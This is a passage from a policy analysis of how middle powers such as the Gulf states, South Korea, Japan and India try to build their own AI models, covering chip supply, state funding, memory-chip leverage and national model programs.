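The Technology Innovation Institute continued its line of smaller Falcon models with the Falcon-H1 family of May 2025, which goes up to 34 billion parameters. The models combine the usual attention mechanism, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, and a component that keeps a running summary of the text and needs less computation. The institute trained them from scratch and reported that the largest matched open models of 70 billion parameters. That is useful for running a model on modest hardware, but it doesn't bring the institute closer to the frontier.

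Humain's main model is ALLaM, and the version behind its Arabic chatbot has 34 billion parameters. The Saudi government's data authority built several earlier versions by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic text. Humain has published little about how it trained the 34-billion version, so it is hard to judge how much that version depends on foreign weights. Humain presents ALLaM as the best model for Arabic, a sensible focus for a company that can't match ChatGPT in English.

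None of these models competes with the leaders, or even with Mistral's Large 4, which Artificial Analysis ranked above every other model from outside the United States and China.

In November 2026 ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company, announced that it would use OpenAI's models to plan production and manage its oil fields, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC already had a 70-billion-parameter model trained on fifty years of its own data. If an oil company with the state's full backing turns to OpenAI for its most important systems, Emirati developers will find it hard to win paying customers elsewhere.

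### Shares, researchers and ties to China

The Gulf states have also bought stakes in the leading American developers. G42 and the state fund Mubadala created MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and hopes to reach a $100 billion portfolio. Qatar's investment authority has invested in Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company.

These minority stakes give their owners a share of any profits but no right to the models. The order of June 2026 covered every foreign person, so owning Anthropic shares gave no protection. The investors have some informal influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told his staff in a 2025 memo that the hope of further investment could give Gulf funds soft power over the company. Such influence might get them earlier access to new models or a better price, but it won't give an Emirati team the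 skills to build one.

The Gulf relies on recruiting researchers from abroad. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and the university's model-building institute has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley as well as Abu Dhabi. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the UAE's concentration of AI talent grew 121% between 2019 and 2025, the fastest rise of any country it measured. That growth started from a low base, so it is little indication of whether the country has enough people for a frontier laboratory. Spring Fu, who runs MBZUAI's executive academy, told Khaleej Times that people are a harder constraint than computing power, because a state can buy chips and deploy money quickly.

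Imported teams also leave easily. Several people who trained the first Falcon models founded Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023. The war has given foreign staff another reason to leave, though their departure would matter less to MBZUAI if they could keep working for it from Paris or California.

China was once the Gulf's alternative supplier. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the 2025 deal extended that break with China to the UAE's AI sector. MBZUAI could still build on Alibaba's Qwen four months later because Qwen's weights are open. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its ties to China. Aramco has run DeepSeek's model in its own data center, and Huawei and Alibaba operate cloud services in the kingdom. If the United States withheld chips, Saudi Arabia could ask China for Huawei's, but Chinese developers already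 want more than Huawei can make.

### A path to the frontier or a lease

The Gulf is arguably buying a path to the frontier. Abu Dhabi has trained large models from scratch since 2023 and can now buy more chips than Mistral can. It can also pay for several failed training runs, which AI21 and Aleph Alpha couldn't. Engineers would gain experience from operating huge clusters, and a state that hosts a gigawatt of chips has some leverage over the companies that use them.

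The leasing interpretation fits the contracts better. American firms would get four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the 2025 draft, and foreign customers will take at least half of the capacity in Humain's latest projects. Oracle and OpenAI will operate Stargate UAE. To do frontier research, G42 would have to turn away paying tenants for years to develop models that the state's own oil company might not choose.

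*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists alignment with an AI superpower among four ways for a smaller state to gain more control over AI. The UAE has taken alignment further than any other middle power. In exchange, it has secured computing power and good access to American models, but has accepted that Washington can withdraw both.

Seizing the clusters in a crisis would not get Abu Dhabi to the frontier. If it took over a finished Stargate UAE, it would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to the average leading American developer's stock at the end of 2025. But it would get no new chips, so its share of the world's computing power would shrink every year. It would also lose the American forces that help protect it from Iranian missiles. The threat of seizure might still have some value in a dispute over access.

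On the evidence so far, the Gulf is mainly leasing out land and power while running a modest research program. A large block of chips reserved for an Emirati developer for several years would signal a change, as would a K2 model trained with ten or twenty times the computing power of the last one. G42 has enough money to do either today.

A Gulf state might instead get the team it lacks by buying an existing developer. MGX and Mistral are already partners in the planned campus at Fouju, and Gulf money could solve Mistral's shortage of capital. But France would probably block a takeover, and a minority stake would strengthen a French developer rather than an Emirati one.

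### The Gulf's prospects to 2030

The UAE could have more computing power on its territory by 2030 than any other middle power, though Iranian missiles and the split into separate sites may delay it. Emirati developers would probably get around a tenth of that computing power. Capital is the Gulf's greatest strength, at least in Abu Dhabi, but Saudi Arabia's Humain still has to raise most of its money. The Gulf's researchers are capable but few, and most come from abroad. The best domestic models, from MBZUAI, are well behind Mistral's and even further behind the frontier. The US government could stop a national effort by removing G42 from a list.

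A Gulf developer is very unlikely to reach the frontier by 2030. The UAE has a better chance than Saudi Arabia of producing a model close behind Mistral's, because it has chips, money and a team that has already trained a model from scratch. Both states are much more likely to matter as places where American companies run their models.

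## South Korea: a state model program and the memory-chip industry

South Korea buys American chips, as do Gulf governments, which rent most of theirs out. But South Korea also has several companies that train models from scratch, and two of its firms make most of the memory that AI chips need. Since June 2025, its science ministry has run a contest to find the country's best model developers.

### How the contest works

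Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the company behind HyperCLOVA; LG AI Research, the electronics group's laboratory; SK Telecom, the largest mobile operator; NC AI, which belongs to a games company; and Upstage, a start-up. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months and give the last two teams more chips during 2027.

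Each team had to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* adds that the comparison was with models from the previous six months, so the target rose as the leading models improved.

The support was modest. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the ministry rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. SK Telecom and Naver had to use their own chips at first. Each team received 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) to buy data, and the teams shared another 30 billion won's worth of data, two-thirds of it broadcast video, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The ministry also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers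 from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues estimate the whole budget at about $350 million, a little over 1% of what an average leading American developer's chips would cost.

The contest does avoid the mistake that ended BLOOM, because the ministry planned from the start to pay for several generations of models.

### The from-scratch rule and the first round

The ministry required teams to initialize the weights themselves, starting from random parameters rather than ones somebody else had trained, because it didn't want them to adapt a foreign model and call it Korean. Teams could borrow published designs and open-source software.

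In January 2026 the ministry scored the first models. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten experts for 35 and a group of 49 users for 25. LG AI Research scored highest in all three parts, according to Digital Today, and NC AI finished last. The ministry then disqualified Naver as well, although its score was high enough to pass.

Naver had used a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver argued it had its own encoders and could replace Alibaba's at any time. Kan and colleagues say the ministry had been unclear about what teams could reuse and settled the rule for such parts only after the teams submitted their models.

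The ministry wanted developers that could rebuild every part of a model themselves, without foreign licences. That is a reasonable test of skill, but Naver had already downloaded its encoder, so there was little risk of losing access to it.

Other entrants faced similar accusations. The head of another Korean start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM. Upstage showed outsiders its training records, and he apologized.

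The ministry now needed a fourth team, but Naver, Kakao and NC AI declined to enter an extra selection round, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

### The second round and the scores

In August 2026 the ministry cut Motif and kept the other three. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif's model had by far the best score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

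| Team | First-round model, parameters (active per token) | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | 102 billion (12 billion) | 37 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | 519 billion (33 billion) | 35 | In the third round |
| LG AI Research | 236 billion (23 billion) | 31 | In the third round |
| Motif | Joined for the second round | 47 | Cut in August 2026 |
| Naver Cloud | 32 billion | – | Disqualified in January 2026 |
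| NC AI | about 100 billion | – | Cut in January 2026 |

The scores are for newer models than the size figures are. In the second round, the two start-ups' models were less than half the size of the other two, according to Kan and colleagues.

Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favored famous names, and the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Motif might also have tuned its model to do well on benchmarks. It objected to the result and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, but in October the contest still included only the other three teams.

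Motif had raised $17 million and had 768 Nvidia B200s, with about a fifth of the computing power of the cluster Mistral used for Large 4. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif 3 cost about $15 million in computing power, including experiments, and at the start of September they called it the best open model from outside China. A month later, Mistral's Large 4 overtook it in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

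Motif 3 shows that a small team can now train a good open model cheaply by building on published research. But even Large 4 scored only 83% as high as Xiaomi's model, the leading Chinese open model, so the best Korean model could not have scored higher than that. The 95% target was relative to the world's best models, including closed ones.

### A larger project beside the contest

Officials concluded that the contest could not close the gap. In October, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap had widened since Anthropic presented Mythos in April, according to *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* (Korea JoongAng Daily). The contest will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. The ministry is due to pick two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

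A separate "frontier AI" project should start in the spring. The government proposed to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in it as a shareholder, perhaps through a new company that several developers would join. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to data, and that private investors would have to match the government's money. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the National Assembly passed a budget on 2 December that includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, probably for the same project with slightly less funding.

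The price works out to about $290,000 per chip. The government paid about $85,000 each for 13,000 earlier chips, based on figures in the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Rubin chips should train models about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and the new sum may also pay for buildings and operation. At that speed, 10,000 Rubin chips equal about 80,000 H100s, or 6% of what the average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025. That share would fall to 1% by the end of 2027 if the leaders' computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year. Matching private money might double South Korea's total.

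Ryu called it unrealistic to compete with the Americans on equal terms (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). He thinks the project can come close to China's best open models, so South Korea's "frontier" project is aiming some months behind the frontier.

### Nvidia's chips and the planned data centers

Nvidia promised South Korea up to 260,000 chips in October 2025, mostly Blackwells. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government would get up to 50,000 each, and Naver 60,000. If all of them were B200s, they would be equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, close to half of what the average leading American developer had at the end of that year. But the five buyers will not pool their chips, and Hyundai wants its share for cars and robots.

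By November 2026 the government had received about 21,000 of the 35,000 chips it is buying directly, measured in B200 equivalents, and expected the rest in early 2027, according to Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc*. A planned National AI Computing Center is to provide another 15,000. The full 50,000 would give South Korea slightly more public computing power than Britain hopes to have by 2030, but universities, institutes and companies will share it.

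Nvidia reaffirmed the pledge after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month. Industry observers warned that some of Nvidia's other promises may have rested on his word alone, according to Nam (2026) in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*.

In July 2026 South Korea announced a far larger plan, worth $919 billion, for 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. In the first phase, SK Group would build 5 gigawatts, the energy group GS 2.4 and Naver 1. With current chips, the data centers planned for 2029 would hold about 9 million H100-equivalents, equal to 60% of the world's stock in January 2026. They would need power equal to about 9% of South Korea's record peak demand.

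Kan and colleagues consider the timetable aggressive but achievable, and have found active sites for 4.4 gigawatts. Naver's own schedule is slower. According to Nvidia (2026), it plans to expand its first site, at Sejong, from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028, which would leave it 800 megawatts to add in a year. Much of the capacity will probably go to OpenAI or Anthropic, as in the Gulf, but in Korea domestic companies would own the sites, so the government could more easily find room for a national developer.

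### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the world's three biggest memory makers, dominate the supply of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections and mounted beside the processor. Nearly all leading AI chips use it, including Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's.

HBM matters because a processor has to fetch a model's parameters from memory each time it produces a token. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, a B200 could read them about 160 times a second from its HBM, which runs at 8 terabytes a second. With ordinary server memory, at roughly half a terabyte a second, it could read them only about ten times, and a faster processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Each pass can serve many users at once, but the ratio between the two speeds stays the same.

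In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix earned a little over half of HBM revenue, and Samsung and the American company Micron earned about a fifth each. Together the two Korean firms earned nearly 80%. Samsung has since been trying to win back customers from SK Hynix, which would move sales from one Korean firm to the other.

If South Korea stopped all memory-chip exports, chips already in data centers would keep working, and chipmakers could use up their stocks for a while. After that, Micron could supply enough memory for only about a fifth of current AI chip production, and new memory plants take years to build. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year, so a fall to a fifth would return them to their level of roughly 21 months earlier. American laboratories could still train models, but they would have to choose between using computing power for research and for customers,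 and switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's wouldn't help.

### Why South Korea can't easily use the lever

The US government would almost certainly send Micron's output to American companies first. Korean developers would then get no new AI chips, because South Korea has no domestic replacement for Nvidia's. Samsung can manufacture advanced processors, so the country has more of the necessary industry than any other middle power except Taiwan. But its AI-chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are well behind Nvidia and AMD in software and scale, according to Kan and colleagues.

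South Korea also relies on the United States for its defense. About 28,500 American troops are stationed there, and the American nuclear arsenal deters North Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American equipment, and in December 2024 Washington used that dependence to restrict both companies' sales of HBM to China.

Cutting off chip exports would also hurt South Korea. Chips made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025. 김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*, reports that the chip boom will bring in 162 trillion won (about $120 billion) more tax in 2027 than the ten-year trend would suggest. The government would lose tax revenue, and SK Hynix would lose Nvidia, its most important customer. Customers would then pay Micron to expand, and some would never return.

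A smaller threat would be more believable. Seoul could require export licences for HBM and issue them slowly, or give buyers from friendly countries priority. It could do this only while memory is scarce, and each use would give Washington another reason to subsidize Micron.

### Access to models or a developer at home

The companies are already using their position in the memory market. SK Telecom's planned 2-gigawatt site will use Vera Rubin systems with SK Hynix memory, and Kan and colleagues think Nvidia has probably secured large volumes of HBM for 2027 on favorable terms. No public contract guarantees South Korea chips in return. The memory makers may be giving up some profit to help the country get chips, which is one reason Kan and colleagues doubt that the national ambition serves the companies' shareholders.

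Memory is the kind of chokepoint that Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend, but it didn't prevent the order of June 2026, which cut Koreans off too. Seoul could offer a steady supply of HBM in exchange for a written exemption from the next such order. Washington would give up little by agreeing and would gain security for its own laboratories, so this looks like the best use of the chokepoint.

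South Korea's leverage from memory chips could also help it get AI chips for a national model, but it would still need a team that can use them well. The memory boom does provide money that most middle powers lack. The extra tax revenue for 2027 alone is about four times the cost of matching the chips that an average leading American developer had at the end of 2025. The government has chosen to put about 3% of that revenue toward an effort on that scale and to use the rest for young people, regional growth, lower debt and other purposes. Memory prices rise and fall sharply, so this money may not last until 2030.

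### South Korea's prospects to 2030

South Korea will have a lot of computing power by 2030 if even half of its data-center plan succeeds, though foreign developers may rent most of it. Capital is available, but the state has committed only about $3.5 billion to a frontier project. The country has capable engineers in several companies, more than Germany or Israel had, but few have worked on the largest training runs. The contest also ended support for the team with the best benchmark results. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to move abroad to find money. The best Korean models are somewhat behind Mistral's. The United States could stop the effort by withholding Nvidia's chips, but it would risk more than if it did the same to Britain or the Gulf states.

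South Korea is unlikely to have a frontier model by 2030, and its government isn't planning for one. But South Korea has a fair chance of matching China's open models. If it spends the money from its memory chips on a single developer, its chance of going further is about as good as France's.

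## Japan: domestic models and SoftBank's investment in OpenAI

South Korea plans to invest about $3.5 billion of public money in its own frontier project. Japan's government has promised nearly twice that for a Japanese model, but the Japanese company SoftBank Group has invested about ten times the government's sum in OpenAI. SoftBank Group, which Masayoshi Son founded and still runs, also controls the British chip designer Arm and SoftBank Corp., one of Japan's main mobile operators.

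### SoftBank's stake and how it paid

SoftBank started investing in OpenAI in September 2024. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its total investment at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company.

SoftBank borrowed most of the money for its latest investment in OpenAI. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports that SoftBank drew $30 billion from a short-term loan facility, repaid it by mid-September and funded the last payment in October with foreign bonds. In the three months to September it raised $56.5 billion, a company record. It raised about $16.6 billion of that against its holdings, including its shares in Arm and Intel, and the rest through bonds and loans. The year before, it sold its Nvidia shares to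 help pay for its investment in OpenAI.

At the end of September, the $54.6 billion that SoftBank had invested in OpenAI was worth $99.6 billion on paper. If OpenAI's shares lost enough value, SoftBank would have to put up more collateral for a $10 billion loan tied to them, or repay it early. SoftBank lost $7 billion in the quarter ending in September, and its shares fell 14.5% on 20 November.

SoftBank also co-founded Stargate, the data-center venture with OpenAI and Oracle. When the partners announced it in January 2025, SoftBank became responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and each reportedly committed $19 billion. SoftBank is also developing a very large site in Ohio. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease there for 8 gigawatts, according to *Masayoshi Son gesteht*, an article on a German investors' website. With current chips, a site of that size could hold about 8.6 million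 H100-equivalents, more than half the world's stock in January 2026. Finishing it will be hard, and SoftBank has already taken a $3.7 billion charge after changing its plans for buying power equipment.

### What the stake gives Japan

SoftBank has little formal power over OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board, and Microsoft owns a larger share than SoftBank does. SoftBank's announcement of the deal mentions no board seat, veto or right to the models' parameters. SoftBank's preferred shares will convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public. The two companies have a joint venture that sells OpenAI's business tools in Japan, but its customers use models that OpenAI controls.

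Japan's government has even less control over OpenAI than SoftBank does, because SoftBank is a private company and OpenAI has to obey the US government. SoftBank already owned more than a tenth of OpenAI when the US government kept the company from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public in 2026. The Ohio site will have a Japanese owner, but it is on American soil and its main tenant is American.

The stake could help Japan reach the frontier only by providing money. At its September value, it was worth more than three times the cost of an average leading American developer's chips. To use that money for Japanese AI, SoftBank would have to sell the shares, settle the loans and choose to spend the rest in Japan, which it has no obligation to do. For now, the investment gives SoftBank's shareholders a chance of a large return but gives Japan no control over a frontier model.

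### Noetra, the state-backed developer

The domestic effort centers on Noetra, a company set up by SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda that has 44 investors. Mynavi News' *国産マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発へ ソフトバンクやソニーなど44社がNoetraに出資* (2026) lists participants including Hitachi, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and the AI developers Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. In June 2026 the economy ministry, METI, chose Noetra for up to ¥1 trillion of support over five years, including about ¥390 billion in the first year, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* (2026).

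The table converts both sums at ¥153.74 to the dollar, a rate that SoftBank used in SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*.

| | SoftBank's stake in OpenAI | State support for Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| In yen | ¥9.9 trillion | up to ¥1 trillion |
| In dollars | $64.6 billion | up to $6.5 billion |
| Who pays | SoftBank, largely with borrowed money | The Japanese state |
| When | 2024 to 2026, fully paid | Fiscal 2026 to 2030, reviewed every year |
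| Who controls the models | OpenAI, under American law | NEDO, a Japanese state agency |

If the first year uses ¥390 billion, the other four years will average about ¥150 billion ($1 billion) each. Leading American developers' costs are rising severalfold over the same period.

In its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO, the agency that runs the program, asked for a team with experience of building models from scratch. Under the call's terms, NEDO will own the intellectual property in the main models and make their trained parameters available to Japanese developers. Outside experts will review the work every year and can recommend changes or an end to the funding. Noetra could receive five years' support if it passes these reviews, whereas BLOOM's team had no money for a second model.

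Noetra will start on chips rented from Japanese providers. It then plans to open a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). By the conversion used for South Korea's Rubin chips, that equals about 220,000 H100s, seven times what Mistral has near Paris. If the leaders' chip stocks keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the cluster will equal about 2% of one American developer's stock when it opens. At the $290,000 per chip implied by South Korea's budget, it would cost $8 billion. That is more than the whole subsidy, so either Noetra's investors will have to pay a good part of it or the Korean figure includes a lot besides chips.

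Japanese press reports in late 2025 described a model with about a trillion parameters, but the official plans give no target size. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026) sets a modest first target of matching the basic performance of the open models Japanese companies commonly use. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Chinese developers are about half a year behind the frontier, so Noetra could meet its first target and still be well behind the leading models.

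### Which models are trained from scratch

Several of Noetra's participants have trained large models before. The results in the table come from the developers' own tests.

| Model | Developer | From scratch? | Parameters | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | SB Intuitions, part of SoftBank | Yes | 460 billion | – |
| PLaMo-100B (2024) | Preferred Networks | Yes | 100 billion | Close to GPT-4 on Japanese tasks |
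| LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | LLM-jp, a national research project | Yes | 172 billion | Ahead of GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests |
| Namazu | Sakana AI | No, it adapts Meta and DeepSeek models | – | – |
| Sawara Small | Sakana AI | Yes, training due to begin in December 2026 | – | Release planned for spring 2027 |

By late 2024, GPT-3.5 was two years old and GPT-4 more than eighteen months old, so these Japanese models were well behind even on tests in Japanese. Such results are not enough to place any of them on Epoch AI's index. Any Japanese models that Artificial Analysis had tested by October 2026 ranked below Mistral's Large 4.

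Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also works on robots and chips, trained PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens (Preferred Networks, 2026). The usual formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the figure for Falcon 180B a year earlier. Preferred Networks has now invested in Noetra and is lending it engineers. SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* describes how Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, led the work on Sarashina, so the new company is starting with some experience.

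The National Institute of Informatics coordinates LLM-jp, a project in which university and company researchers build models together and publish the data and code. Many people have learned from it how large-scale training works, but it has neither customers nor a budget comparable to Noetra's.

Sakana AI, founded in 2023 by former Google researchers, became known for getting more out of other companies' models, for example by combining them with its own in its Fugu system. In October 2026 it announced Sawara, its first large model built from scratch. It hopes to follow the small version with one that has several hundred billion parameters or more. According to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始* (2026), the company argues that most computing power goes into experiments, so a small team that uses AI to run better experiments can make up for having fewer chips. Motif's results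 in South Korea give this argument some support. But OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI to speed up their research, and they have far more chips.

David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, says Japan's security services can't take access to American or Chinese models for granted, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. Public bodies also ask to see the training data and to run models on their own machines. They can run an adapted foreign model themselves, but they can't see its training data unless its maker has published it.

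### Electricity, pay and researchers

Japan imports nearly all its oil, gas and coal, and most of the nuclear reactors that ran before the 2011 Fukushima accident haven't restarted. The grid is also split between 50-hertz power in the east and 60-hertz in the west, with only a few converter stations linking them. Humain's latest order of Nvidia chips, almost as many as Noetra wants, needs 84 megawatts. Japan can supply that much for Noetra, but a gigawatt campus like the one planned at Fouju would be much harder to connect.

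Japanese companies pay AI researchers far less than American laboratories do, and the yen has lost about a third of its dollar value since the start of 2021, which makes American salaries even more attractive. Noetra's staff are mostly engineers on loan from its investors and from AIST, a national research institute. This arrangement gathers scarce people quickly, but engineers who expect to return to Sony or NEC may be less committed to Noetra, and they will take what they have learned with them. NEDO doubts that Japanese developers can keep up alone and requires the project to work with researchers abroad.

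### Chip-making equipment and materials

Japan's position is much stronger further up the supply chain. Liu and Turobov find that Japanese firms operate in a wide range of its layers but hold fewer positions in each, and that government policy focuses most on equipment. Industry estimates of Japan's world market share are rough but consistently high.

| Product | Main Japanese makers | Approximate share |
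|---|---|---|
| Machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it | Tokyo Electron | 90% |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that carries a chip's pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | 90%, all makers together |
| Insulating film for the packages of high-end processors | Ajinomoto | over 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | half |
| Chip testers | Advantest | over half |

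ASML's most advanced machines can't make chips without photoresist, a chemical that spoils within months, so factories can't stockpile it for long. If Japan stopped exporting it, chip production in Taiwan would suffer much sooner than under a ban on new machines. The Japanese state also has direct control over one supplier, JSR, which a state-backed fund bought in 2024.

Japan has tried something like this on a small scale. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, it tightened controls on photoresist and two other chemicals sold to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running and began to look for other suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Restricting exports to the United States would be far riskier, since Japan relies on American forces for its defense and on Nvidia for its AI chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using such positions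 to apply pressure. It recommends that middle powers make the mutual dependence more visible and better organized, because that dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. Because of Japan's strength in equipment and materials, cutting the country off would also hurt the United States, but that strength doesn't help Noetra train a better model.

### Why Japan is aiming at robots

METI and NEDO want Noetra's models mainly for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factories. The roadmap starts with a language and reasoning model, adds images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and aims for a model that understands space and physical properties by fiscal 2030. METI hopes Japanese firms will take more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth about ¥20 trillion ($130 billion) a year. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026)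 reports a goal of 10 million such robots in Japan by 2040.

NEDO gives some of its reasons in the program's basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. One is that Japanese factories hold data that isn't on the internet, and NEDO wants companies to be able to use it without handing it to a foreign developer. Another is that foreign trade controls could determine whether there is a market for Japanese general-purpose models. If the United States restricted access to its models, Japanese firms would need domestic ones, but few would pay for a weaker substitute while the American models are on sale. Cheap Chinese open models reduce the demand further.

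The plan's weak point is competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan, according to figures Brookings cites. Brookings therefore recommends that Japan avoid competing on price and sell to hospitals, power grids, railways and other customers that would refuse a Chinese system at any price. METI also wants 80% of the Japanese firms working on physical AI to use the national model by fiscal 2030, but it counts only firms that receive state support, so reaching the target would be weak evidence that the model is good.

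The focus on robots will probably leave Japan further from the frontier as measured by Epoch AI's index. Noetra will start like any other developer, because it needs a good language model first. It will then spend chips and researchers on video, sensor data and movement, which do little for scores in mathematics or software. The focus would bring Japan closer only if the leading models came to depend on learning from the physical world, as Yann LeCun expects. The factory data would then be valuable, although OpenAI or a Chinese robot maker could collect its own.

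### Japan's prospects to 2030

If Noetra builds its cluster on time, it should have about 220,000 H100-equivalents from mid-2028. That would be a respectable amount for a middle power but a tiny share of what the leaders will have. Japan has plenty of capital, but SoftBank, its boldest investor, has put its money into OpenAI, an American developer. Some Japanese engineers have trained large models, but few have done so at frontier scale, and better pay abroad may draw them away. Japan's best models are behind Mistral's and probably behind South Korea's. The United States could stop the effort by withholding Rubin chips, but doing so would put its own supply of chip-making materials at some risk.

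Japan is very unlikely to have a frontier model by 2030, and less likely to than France or South Korea, because its program isn't designed to produce one. It has a better chance of building one of the best models for running factories and robots.

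## India: many engineers, little computing power

Japan has money for a national model but few engineers who have trained one at the largest scale. India has many more engineers but much less public money for AI. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, Indian developers accounted for about a fifth of the AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, second only to Americans. India has about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

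Both figures are rough. A student's exercise on GitHub counts as much as a research tool, so the first figure measures activity better than skill. The second is based on two estimates. According to Usmani's *Renewable energy demand could rise as data centres surge in India* (2026), the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects India's AI data centers to grow almost 24-fold to 6.5 gigawatts by 2030, which implies about 0.27 gigawatts now. Europe 2031 puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

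### How the IndiaAI Mission works

In March 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program worth ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion). According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44% of the money goes to computing power, 19% to domestic models, 19% to finance for start-ups, and 0.2% to safety.

Fifteen private companies list their chips on a government portal, where start-ups, universities and public bodies can apply for time at about ₹65 ($0.70) an hour. The state pays the companies part of the cost. By June 2026 the pool had more than 45,000 chips, compared with a first target of 10,000 reported by Business Standard (2026). If each were as fast as an H100, the pool would equal 0.3% of the world's stock. The government has also ordered its own machine, rated at 1.1 exaflops (1.1 quintillion operations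 per second), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That equals about 1,100 H100s if the rating is for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training.

Accounts differ on what the teams building models pay for computing. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, India's best-known developer, says about 20 start-ups, including his own, got a 40% discount. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites a person close to the program as saying the state covers the start-ups' whole computing bill. The state can also become a shareholder. It has invested $21 million in Soket AI, and the investment will convert into shares at the company's next funding round. It may also take 1–2% of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

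Most of the chips seem to be idle. Financial Express quotes an estimate that nearly 80% are unused. By the end of July 2026, officials had approved 9.3 million chip-hours, which the whole pool could supply in under nine days. That total may leave out long reservations by the model teams. Sarvam alone received 4,000 chips, according to The Federal, and they would use 9.3 million chip-hours in about three months.

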